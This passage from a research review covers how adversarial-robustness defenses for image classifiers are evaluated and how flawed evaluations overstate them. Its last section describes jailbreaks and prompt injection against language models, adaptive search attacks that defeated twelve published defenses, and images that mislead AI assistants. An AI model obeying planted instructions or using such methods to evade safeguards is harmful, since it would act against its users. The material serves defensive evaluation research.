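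The likely cause is the stability term, which doesn't use the correct label. The network can keep this term low by becoming stable, or by becoming so irregular that the training attack no longer finds the changes to a picture that would alter the network's output. In some epochs, the network was more accurate on attacked training pictures than on clean ones.

This is a problem for early stopping in particular. If researchers choose the checkpoint with PGD, they will tend to pick one where PGD fails, and so select for masking. Li and colleagues therefore check at every epoch whether the attack has finished its work:

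$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta\in S}\;\left\langle x+\delta-x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k)\right\rangle.$$

Here $x^k$ is the picture at the end of the attack. The formula uses the gradient at that point to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the allowed region. A value near zero means that the attack has converged. When the value is too high, they discard that checkpoint and add random noise to the pictures in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which usually gets the network out of the masked state. In the affected runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in normal runs.

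The problem was rare on CIFAR-10, appearing in one of six runs with β at 1 and in none with β at 3 or 6. The objection also doesn't apply to the small lead of TRADES over adversarial training, because Pang's and Gowal's teams both measured that lead with much stronger attacks than ten-step PGD.

### What has raised robust accuracy since 2020

The best CIFAR-10 models now score more than 20 points above the early-stopped baseline. The comparisons below each change mainly one thing, so they suggest where those points came from. The first four are from Gowal and colleagues. The rest use results from RobustBench or results that Wu, Song and colleagues collected in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper.

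| Change | Network | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother activation function | WRN-28-10 | 0.8 |
| Averaging the weights | WRN-28-10 | 1.4 |
| Larger network | WRN-34-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | 2.1 |
| 500,000 extra photographs | WRN-28-10 | 7.6 |
| Better image generator | WRN-70-16 | 4.6 |
| New loss, same number of generated pictures | WRN-28-10 | 0.4 |
| Transformer, same generated pictures and epochs | ViT-B/2 or ViT-L/2 instead of WRN-70-16 | 0.6 or 1.5 |
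| 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 | ViT-L/2 | 2.8 |

Each of these gains depends on the rest of the training recipe, so they can't simply be added together. The row for extra images also includes a longer run, which processed about twice as many training images in total.

#### Larger networks and steadier weights

Larger networks are more robust, and adding depth seems to be a better use of computation than adding width. A WRN-46-15 took about as long to train as a WRN-28-20 and was about one point more robust. But increasing network size does little to reduce robust overfitting, as the early-stopping experiments with wider networks showed.

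Weight averaging does help with it. The program keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after every update moves it slightly toward the current weights:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

Only the averaged weights are tested. With Gowal and colleagues' value of τ, the average mostly reflects the last four epochs. Weight changes that help on one batch and hurt on the next tend to cancel out, and the averaged weights usually lie in a flatter region, where small changes to them hardly affect the loss. Robust accuracy then stays near its peak for about 25 epochs instead of falling almost at once, so the exact choice of checkpoint matters less.

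Adversarial weight perturbation, another method from 2020, aims directly for flat regions. Before each update, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on the attacked pictures. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This penalizes networks that fit their training pictures only at one precise setting of the weights, and so reduces robust overfitting. RobustBench lists a WRN-34-10 trained this way at 56.17% robust accuracy without extra data, about two points above the retuned TRADES. However, the method did not fix the masking in Li and colleagues' unstable TRADES runs.

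Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, weight averaging and the smoother activation function in a WRN-34-20. The model reached 56.86% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.4 points more than the early-stopped model of the same size trained on the same data. A WRN-70-16, with 267 million weights instead of 186 million, scored only 0.3 points higher.

#### More pictures

Extra data made a much larger difference. With 500,000 additional photographs, the combined recipe's robust accuracy rose to 65.88%. But the supply of useful photographs was limited. Gowal and colleagues ranked pictures from a large collection by how confidently a CIFAR-10 classifier recognized them, then trained on the top 200,000, 500,000 or one million. Robust accuracy was 57.29%, 59.12% and 58.89% respectively. Beyond some point, the additional pictures probably no longer showed any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

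Researchers can generate as many relevant pictures as they want, usually with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures like those it was trained on. RobustBench does not count generated pictures as extra data, so its top models, which train on them, appear in the same category as networks trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

The quality of the generated pictures matters at least as much as the number. In 2021, a WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million generated pictures reached 66.10%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) reached 70.69% with the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs, using half as many pictures from a better generator. With the smaller WRN-28-10, training on 20 million of the better pictures beat training on 100 million of the older ones by 3.9 points.

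Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of generated images by varying their share of each batch. For each share, they trained a ViT-B/2 transformer for 1,000 epochs and tested it with 40 steps of PGD.

| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

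A network trained only on generated images did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of real and generated images. The 17-point improvement from the first row, which used no generated images, to the best row overstates the gain for networks in general, because transformers need a lot of data and the run without generated images had no early stopping to limit overfitting.

Generated pictures reduce robust overfitting because each one usually appears too few times for the network to memorize it. In a run of 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated pictures making up 80% of each batch, each generated picture appears less than twice on average. Real pictures still appear about 400 times each, but memorizing them can lower the loss on only a fifth of each batch.

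Wu and colleagues tested their final checkpoints, without early stopping. Training a ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%. Rice and colleagues had seen networks lose eight points between the best and last epochs of a 200-epoch run, so with enough new images, longer training improved robustness instead of reducing it.

#### Scaling laws and their ceiling

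*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) offers formulas to predict how much robustness improves with more data, larger networks and longer training. The formulas also include the quality of the generated images, because poor images limit what a larger network or a longer run can achieve.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. One reason is that some of the altered images fool people too, so they are no longer valid adversarial examples. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, a change of 8/255 can evidently alter what a person sees, so 100% is not a sensible target for this benchmark.

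#### Transformers

Until recently, Wide ResNets held nearly all the top places for CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. They used the TRADES objective and the 50 million generated images from Wang and colleagues. After 2,000 epochs, their ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% and the Wide ResNet WRN-70-16 scored 70.69%, although the transformer had a third as many weights.

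Part of that 0.6-point lead comes from tuning. Wu and colleagues tried five values of β and compared them on the test set rather than on held-out training images. With β at 5, the value that had worked best for Wide ResNets, the transformer scored 70.98%, and its lead fell by half. They also checked whether the different optimizer could explain the lead. It made training the transformer possible but improved a WRN-28-10 by only 0.11 points.

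The larger ViT-L/2 scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. Most of its advantage over the older Wide ResNet therefore came from longer training.

### New ideas on top of the strongest networks

New objectives add little once the data are equal. With a WRN-28-10 and 20 million generated images, the Decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss, published in 2024, scored 67.73%, compared with 67.31% for the older loss. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 39.18% and 38.77%. These differences of 0.4 points are about as large as the sampling error on 10,000 test images, though both favor the newer loss, which is weak evidence that it helps. The transformers that set the 2025 record still used TRADES, an objective from 2019.

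Some training objectives also make weak attacks less effective. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART, another variant of adversarial training, and measured 71.08% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Their stronger attacks reduced this to 60.63%.

Components added to a finished network have done worse. MeanSparse seemed to improve several of the leading models. Another method replaced part of a network with a block that solves a differential equation. The block was supposed to draw altered pictures back toward a stable state. RobustBench lists the results of both AutoAttack and better adapted attacks.

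| Addition | Data | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the model of Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a modified Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the model of Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

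Each addition appeared to gain between one and five points under AutoAttack, but under a suitable attack each left the network with a lower score than it had started with. Tuning the baseline equally would not have exposed these false gains, because the baseline in each case was the same trained network.

### The best results and what they cost

In April 2026, the model from Bartoldson and colleagues still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. It is a WRN-94-16, a much larger network than Rice and colleagues used, and it was trained on 300 million generated images for 10,000 epochs, 50 times as many epochs as theirs. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

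The highest published robust accuracy is 74.97%, which Wu and colleagues measured with AutoAttack on a ViT-L/2 that the leaderboard does not include. Its clean accuracy was 95.76%. The network has 302 million weights and was trained on 50 million generated images. At the speed they report, 10,000 epochs would have taken about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI chips. They acknowledge that many researchers cannot afford this. Fair baselines also become much more expensive, because showing that a new objective helps at this level requires training at least two such networks.

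The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk as training sets have grown. An ordinary WRN-28-10 classifies 96.0% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, according to Bunzel. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone, Gowal and colleagues got 84.85% from this architecture, a loss of about 11 points. With 20 million good generated pictures, Wang and colleagues got 92.44%, a loss of less than four points. The true loss may be somewhat larger, because an ordinary classifier might also improve if it trained on the generated pictures.

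Robust models lose more accuracy on unaltered images when the task is harder. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, they lose an average of 17.47 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet, where epsilon is only 4/255. Even on CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models in Bunzel's comparison average 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier, which is 99.5% accurate. The leading RobustBench model misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered test images, nearly 13 times as many as that classifier.

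## What must a robustness paper now show, and do papers comply?

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for defense papers based on early failures. They included only items that would have exposed several flawed evaluations they knew of. Nearly all of the list concerns attacks. On comparisons, they mainly ask researchers to explain differences from earlier work and to quote the lowest accuracy measured for a competing defense, rather than the figure its designers first published. They do not ask researchers to retrain the baseline. A year later, retraining the baseline with early stopping eliminated the published lead of TRADES, which showed why this step matters.

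The table combines the rules for attacks with those for baselines. The examples are defenses from earlier sections.

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| State the attacker's goal, knowledge and limit | A claim that nobody can test |
| Run attacks until more steps stop helping | Ensemble Diversity kept 48% under ten short steps and 0% under longer attacks |
| Plot accuracy against epsilon until it falls to guessing or below | Error Correcting Codes seemed to keep nearly 40% where 10% is the most possible |
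| Include attacks that use no gradients | k-Winners-Take-All was weakest against Square Attack |
| Design an attack for the whole defense | The Odds are Odd caught confident adversarial examples but not ones that imitated clean pictures |
| Release the code and the trained weights | Rounding in the code of Error Correcting Codes blocked the gradients |
| Tune the baseline and stop it early, with the same architecture, data and computation | TRADES seemed almost ten points better than adversarial training |
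| Choose checkpoints and settings on held-out pictures | The method with the most tuning gets the most lucky results |
| Test the model without each component | MeanSparse seemed to improve networks that it made slightly worse |

### Rules for attacks

A precise threat model makes a robustness claim testable and limits which attacks can refute it. If designers claim robustness to l-2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that causes misclassifications with l-infinity changes of 0.1 is informative but does not refute the claim.

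To check that an attack has converged, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and seeing whether accuracy falls further. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, gradient attacks usually need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000 queries. Attacking one defense took a million gradient steps. Designers can't avoid these long tests by limiting attackers to a few steps in the threat model, because few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

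Attacks that don't use gradients mainly test for gradient masking. Some use only the model's final label, so a defense has fewer ways to disrupt them by accident. But these attacks work poorly on randomized defenses, so their failure there is weak evidence of robustness. For those defenses, the researcher can fix the random choices and attack the resulting deterministic model. If the attack still fails, it probably contains a mistake.

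Carlini and colleagues say that a defense must, at a bare minimum, be robust against an attacker who does not know about it. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even that test. They regret not making this explicit, and discourage others from citing the study to justify such a weak test.

A new attack also needs testing, and its designers can run it on defenses that others have already broken or on a model built to be vulnerable. Releasing code helps outsiders find the remaining mistakes and saves them a great deal of work. In the 2018 study of ICLR defenses, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

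Carlini and colleagues describe the items on the list as "neither necessary nor sufficient", and the first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and the original paper on adversarial training did not satisfy them all, even though it described one of the strongest defenses known.

### Rules for baselines

A fair baseline uses the same architecture, training images (including any generated ones) and amount of computation as the new method. If the new method takes twice as long per epoch, the baseline should get a longer run or a larger network. The baseline's settings should also be tuned as carefully as the new method's, since weight decay alone can change robust accuracy by several points.

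Both methods should choose their checkpoints on held-out images, then be evaluated once on the test set. Choosing the checkpoints may require a stronger attack than PGD, as the unstable TRADES runs showed.

An ablation removes one component to see what it contributes. Retraining without the component measures its effect on training, while removing it from the finished network shows whether the network was already robust without it. With a suitable attack, the second test would have exposed the problem with MeanSparse. Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing the attack itself by removing everything meant to provide robustness and leaving the supporting changes in place. If the model still seems robust, those changes are probably disrupting the attack.

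### The rules applied to an invented paper

Suppose a paper proposes training a network with a new loss and passing each image through a random filter before classifying it. It reports 61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 47% for adversarial training. All numbers here are invented.

| What the paper reports | Reason for suspicion | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 61% under 10 steps of PGD, 58% under 20 | The attack has not converged | Keep doubling the steps until accuracy levels off |
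| 56% under Square Attack | An attack without gradients should not do better than PGD | Average the gradients over many random filters |
| A plot of accuracy that ends at 8/255 | It can't reveal an attack that fails at any size of change | Extend the plot to half the pixel range, where accuracy can't exceed 10% |
| 60% under an "adaptive" attack that broke an earlier filter | It does hardly better than ordinary PGD | Check whether it finds adversarial examples known to exist |
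| 47% for a baseline from the last of 200 epochs | The baseline has probably overfitted | Retrain it with early stopping and tuned settings |
| Best checkpoint of the new method, chosen on test pictures | The choice favors lucky checkpoints | Choose again on held-out pictures |
| The filter adds nine points and the loss adds five | Both gains come from the ten-step attack | Repeat the ablation with the strongest attack |

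Suppose outside researchers then run these tests. A stronger attack lowers the new method's score to 50% and the published baseline's to 45%. The retrained baseline scores 54% under the original attack and 52% under the stronger one.

| | Gain over the published baseline | Gain over the retrained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 14 points | 7 points |
| Stronger attack | 5 points | −2 points |

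Correcting only the attack would leave a respectable gain, and so would correcting only the baseline. The claim fails once the researchers do both.

### Automatic signs that an attack went wrong

A reader can spot some of these problems in the published numbers, but others appear only while the attack is running. Pintor's six indicators detect the latter from measurements that software can take.

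| What the indicator detects | Usual fix |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Use BPDA |
| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at points very close to the picture | Average gradients with EOT |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that was not one | Return the best picture found |
| The loss was still clearly improving in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
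| The result fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| An attack with no limit on the change fails | Use a different loss |

The third problem was widespread. In the four most popular Python libraries for such attacks, PGD returned the last picture even if an earlier one had fooled the model. That fix can be automated, but the last two fixes usually require someone who understands the defense.

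Pintor's team applied the indicators to seven defenses, with 100 pictures each, and at least one indicator fired for every original evaluation. After the team fixed the evaluations, accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation and from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All. Two indicators still fired on some pictures for k-Winners-Take-All. These warnings were correct, because a tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to less than 1%. The team knew in advance that most of these evaluations were wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect familiar mistakes, but not how often they would miss new ones.

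The indicators can also raise false alarms. In another group of six recent models, the indicator for unlimited attacks fired on every one, and the team concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The warning was justified for the detector by Stutz and colleagues, where the automatic search by Yao and colleagues found far more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. The other five models came from RobustBench, and on leading models from that leaderboard the same search hardly improved on AutoAttack. Evidently, an unlimited attack can get stuck even on a model whose measured accuracy at 8/255 is nearly right.

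### Planting adversarial examples

A more direct way to test an attack is to run it on a model that is known to have adversarial examples. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) creates such a model by replacing only the last layer of the defended network, so any earlier component that disrupts gradients stays in place.

For a test picture $x_c$, they draw two sets of random variants:

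$$X_{\text{inner}}=\{x: d(x,x_c)<\xi\epsilon\},\qquad X_{\text{edge}}=\{x: d(x,x_c)=\epsilon\},$$

where $d$ is the size of the change and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1. The inner set also contains the picture itself. They then train a new last layer $g$ to give the inner variants one label and the edge variants another. With $f^*$ as the rest of the network, the new model is

$$h(x)=g(f^*(x)).$$

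If $g$ separates the two sets perfectly, every edge variant is an adversarial example for $x_c$ within the limit. If it can't, they skip that picture. They run the original paper's attack on $h$ and count how often it succeeds. To pass, an attack needs to succeed on at least 95% of pictures. It should also do much better than random guessing with about the same number of tries, because otherwise the planted examples may have been easy to find.

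A detector needs two versions of this test. The regular version plants examples that the detector accepts. The inverted version reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack must find examples that the detector would normally reject. Without the inverted version, an attack that ignores the detector could pass because the detector rarely rejects anything in the artificial task.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the attacks used to evaluate thirteen published defenses could find planted examples, and eleven of the evaluations failed. (These thirteen defenses overlap with the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues attacked but are not the same group.) Two of those eleven defenses were still unbroken. Sarkar and colleagues had claimed 60.15% robust accuracy for one of them, but their attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The code had let the network's normalization statistics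 change during the attack. With those statistics frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack found a planted example every time and lowered the defense's accuracy to 1% or less.

The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The attack used to evaluate it did not account for the detector, and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack that also matched the features of an ordinary picture scored 99% and lowered robust accuracy from the claimed 99% to below 12%.

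Two faulty evaluations passed the planted test. In EMPIR's evaluation, the attack worked, but the designers had aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted test can't reveal this mistake because the new model classifies every clean picture correctly. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

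An attack can also fail the test and still break a defense, as four of the improved attacks did. A low test score is therefore a reason to distrust high robust accuracy, but not low robust accuracy.

### A 2026 study of attack paths

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether measurements taken during a PGD attack also indicate how robust a model is. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale clothing pictures, and always attacked them with 20 PGD steps. One network was trained with an epsilon of 0.1 and another with 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

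| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss rose in nearly the same way on both networks, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish strong models from weak ones. But he compared accuracies at an epsilon of 0.2 with loss curves recorded at 0.1, where the two networks were about equally robust and one would expect similar curves. The accuracies are more useful because they show why a paper should report more than one epsilon. The networks differ by only about two points at 0.1, but by 60 points at 0.2.

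### More adaptive tests, but not always good ones

Adaptive attacks were rare in 2017 and nearly universal by 2020, which is the clearest sign of compliance. Tramèr and colleagues took the figures for 2017 and 2018 from the 2017 study of detectors and the 2018 study of ICLR papers, so the trend is based on small groups of papers chosen in different ways. Access to code had also improved, and all thirteen teams whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues attacked had published their code or supplied it on request.

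Pintor's team nevertheless calls the 2019 guidelines "mostly neglected", because those thirteen defenses were still badly evaluated. This is a somewhat unfair measure of the guidelines' effect, since at least one of the thirteen, Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, dates from 2018, before they existed.

Researchers can also follow the 2019 checklist without gaining much from it. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), evidently added later, answers it item by item. Under "threat model", it mentions that the defense has no detector, no denoiser and no masked gradients, but doesn't say how much the attacker can change the input or what the attacker knows. Under "adaptive attacks", it lists two standard attacks and one designed for the method. Many of the other answers are a few words or a reference to a figure.

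As for baselines, early stopping was still rare among the training methods that Pang and colleagues surveyed in 2020. Outside checks were also scarce when the checklist appeared. Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated defenses for every ten that proposed them.

### Nine defenses that adapt at test time

Some later defenses do extra optimization whenever they classify a picture, adjusting the picture to remove an attacker's changes or adjusting the network itself. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine of these defenses, seven of which had appeared at conferences or workshops. Each row of the table compares the same underlying network with and without a defense, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 except where marked.

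| Defense | Reported | Re-measured | Network without it | Time to classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang (2021) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times as long |
| Chen (2021), at 2/255 | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| Wu (2021) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Alfarra (2022) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Shi (2020) | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Qian (2021) | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
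| Hwang (2021) | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Mao (2021) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Yoon (2021) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

(Chen's paper reported 50%. The 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues measured when they rebuilt the defense and repeated its original attack.)

None of the nine defenses improved a network that was already reasonably robust, and four made such a network slightly or clearly worse. Yoon's defense added robustness to an ordinary network, but its robust accuracy of 33.7% is far below what adversarial training achieves without extra computation at test time.

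The original tests broke several of the rules. Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, but BPDA was enough to build one. In Shi's evaluation, one-step FGSM often beat PGD, which is one of the five warning signs. Alfarra's defense only increases the network's confidence in the label it already predicts, so in principle it can't change that label. An attack that used only the final labels worked equally well with and without the defense.

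Kang's and Mao's teams made an easily missed mistake when they ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and then tested the full defense on the resulting pictures. When AutoAttack fails, it returns the original picture. The underlying networks were fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" pictures had not been altered. Kang's defense had 60.9% accuracy under this procedure. Its accuracy was 52.2% with Auto-PGD, which supplied altered pictures even when they had not fooled the underlying network.

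Croce and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every such defense with its underlying network, and trying attacks built on that network as well as attacks on the full system. They found that no single attack worked best against all nine defenses.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, above the best models on RobustBench at the time.

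The network receives several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. It makes predictions at several layers because an attack that makes the last layer label a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers predicting "dog". CrossMax, a method for combining these predictions, subtracts each layer's highest score, then subtracts each class's highest score across layers, and then uses a middle or lower-ranked score for each class instead of the average. This should stop one overconfident layer from deciding the result.

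Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when they attacked their model by altering pictures to raise the score of a class, the changes looked like that class to people. They hypothesized that a model with this property will also be robust.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its official code and built a stronger attack from known techniques. Each row below adds to the one before it, except the last, which counts a picture as robust only if it also withstood a separate attack based on Auto-PGD.

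| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, adjusted steps and a logit-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with the second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples, then using those examples against the real defense. This worked because CrossMax had masked the gradients. The original attack also found only 60% of planted examples in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, so its designers could have discovered the problem before publishing. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test pictures per dataset, which could cause a sampling error of a few points but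 can't explain a fall of 51 points.

Their own first version contained a serious mistake. The attack ran in several stages, and the code limited each stage to 8/255 from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so a pixel could move by 80/255 after ten stages. Fort (2025) found the error and reported changes as large as 160/255, twenty times the limit, in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He wrote that the defense keeps "non-trivial robustness" under a correct attack.

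The figures in the table are from the corrected version, in which Zhang and colleagues thank Fort for finding the bug. These figures are far below the original claim but compatible with his statement, since an ordinary network would normally drop to about zero. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked pictures to disk and check them with a separate program. They could not test the versions with claimed accuracies of 78% and 51%, because neither the trained models nor their training code was public.

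Fort also observed that attacks on strong versions of the defense, when kept within the correct limit, often change images in ways that are meaningful to people, and suggested that researchers reconsider how they measure robustness. Zhang and colleagues saw such changes in some images but not all. ME-Net had already shown that attacks on a model can produce meaningful changes even when the model is much less robust than claimed.

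### Objections to the rules

Designers can reasonably complain that they can never prove that no stronger attack exists, so a critic could reject any result by saying they should have tried harder. Zimmermann and colleagues answer by comparing a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader who doubts a proof need not disprove the theorem, because one faulty line is enough. Similarly, a critic of a defense can point to an attack that misses planted adversarial examples. This makes criticism more specific, but it also places the burden of proof on designers, since the starting assumption is that a new defense does not work, which the record of published defenses justifies. Passing every test still doesn't prove robustness, so designers should present their result as an upper bound on robustness.

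Strict rules may also discourage new ideas. Croce and colleagues warn that RobustBench's admission rules could hold back useful defenses. A reviewer who applied the 2019 checklist mechanically might have rejected the original paper on adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues point out that adversarial training itself revived an idea that others had tried and dismissed. They want new defenses to meet a high standard of evidence, but they don't oppose revisiting failed ideas, and they consider the multi-resolution method useful for generating and interpreting images. Researchers can publish an idea like that without claiming state-of-the-art robustness. The computing demands of testing are harder to avoid. When a defense takes hundreds of times as long to classify a picture, a thorough attack becomes very slow, and a small team may not have enough computing power for both the attack and a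 well-trained baseline.

Others object that real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to eight steps per pixel. Someone disguising malware can make large changes as long as the program still works, and someone attacking a camera can use a sticker. Carlini and colleagues accept that the limit is narrow and ask designers who claim general robustness to also test rotations, noise and common kinds of image damage. They add that worst cases are worth studying even without attackers. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a directed search may find it.

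Changes too small to notice have also become more useful to attackers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes slightly altered images that cause widely used AI assistants to respond to something other than what the user sees. Unlike a visible sticker, these changes give the user no reason to suspect the image. Ordinary PGD against publicly available models was enough to create the images. But the attackers had no access to the assistants' weights, so a white-box score on CIFAR-10 is at best indirect evidence of how well a defense would protect these assistants.

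## Do the same lessons hold for language models and privacy defenses?

Two kinds of attack on language models resemble adversarial examples. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email, and the model follows them. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker gets what they want, so a low rate favors the defense. Weak attacks have made these defenses look good too. The lesson about baselines is harder to apply, because researchers have not agreed on one.

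### Twelve defenses tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Defense designers had generally tested with a fixed set of old attacks, or with a brief general-purpose search that they did not adapt to the defense. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at the USENIX Security 2026 conference.

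In their automated attacks, a program proposes a text, scores the defended system's response, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. As with the thirteen image defenses, the attacks used existing ideas. For each defense, the team chose the method that seemed most likely to work and gave it plenty of computation.

| Type of defense | Examples | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
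|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Adds instructions or markers, or repeats the user's request | 95% to 99% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Fine-tunes the model on known attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier blocks suspicious text | 71% to 94% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Runs a hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 95% to 100% |

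Results for the MELON defense show the risk of relying on a secret method. Attackers who knew nothing about the defense succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

The most detailed results come from AgentDojo, a simulated office in which a model uses tools such as email while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. The search attack had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios.

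| Defense | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
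| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so any defense added to that model would have scored perfectly against it. PIGuard withstood the search best on Gemini, but it stopped the model from finishing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise do.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness. Most of their results support this, but Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of tasks completed. That 28-point drop is too large to explain by the small sample of 80 scenarios. They expect a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini as well, which is plausible, but they did not run one.

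They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the same kinds of system for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them may have tried a scenario that the search attacked only once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

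### Why the image methods do not transfer directly

On images, PGD finds adversarial examples far better than any person could. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why no comparable attack exists for language models.

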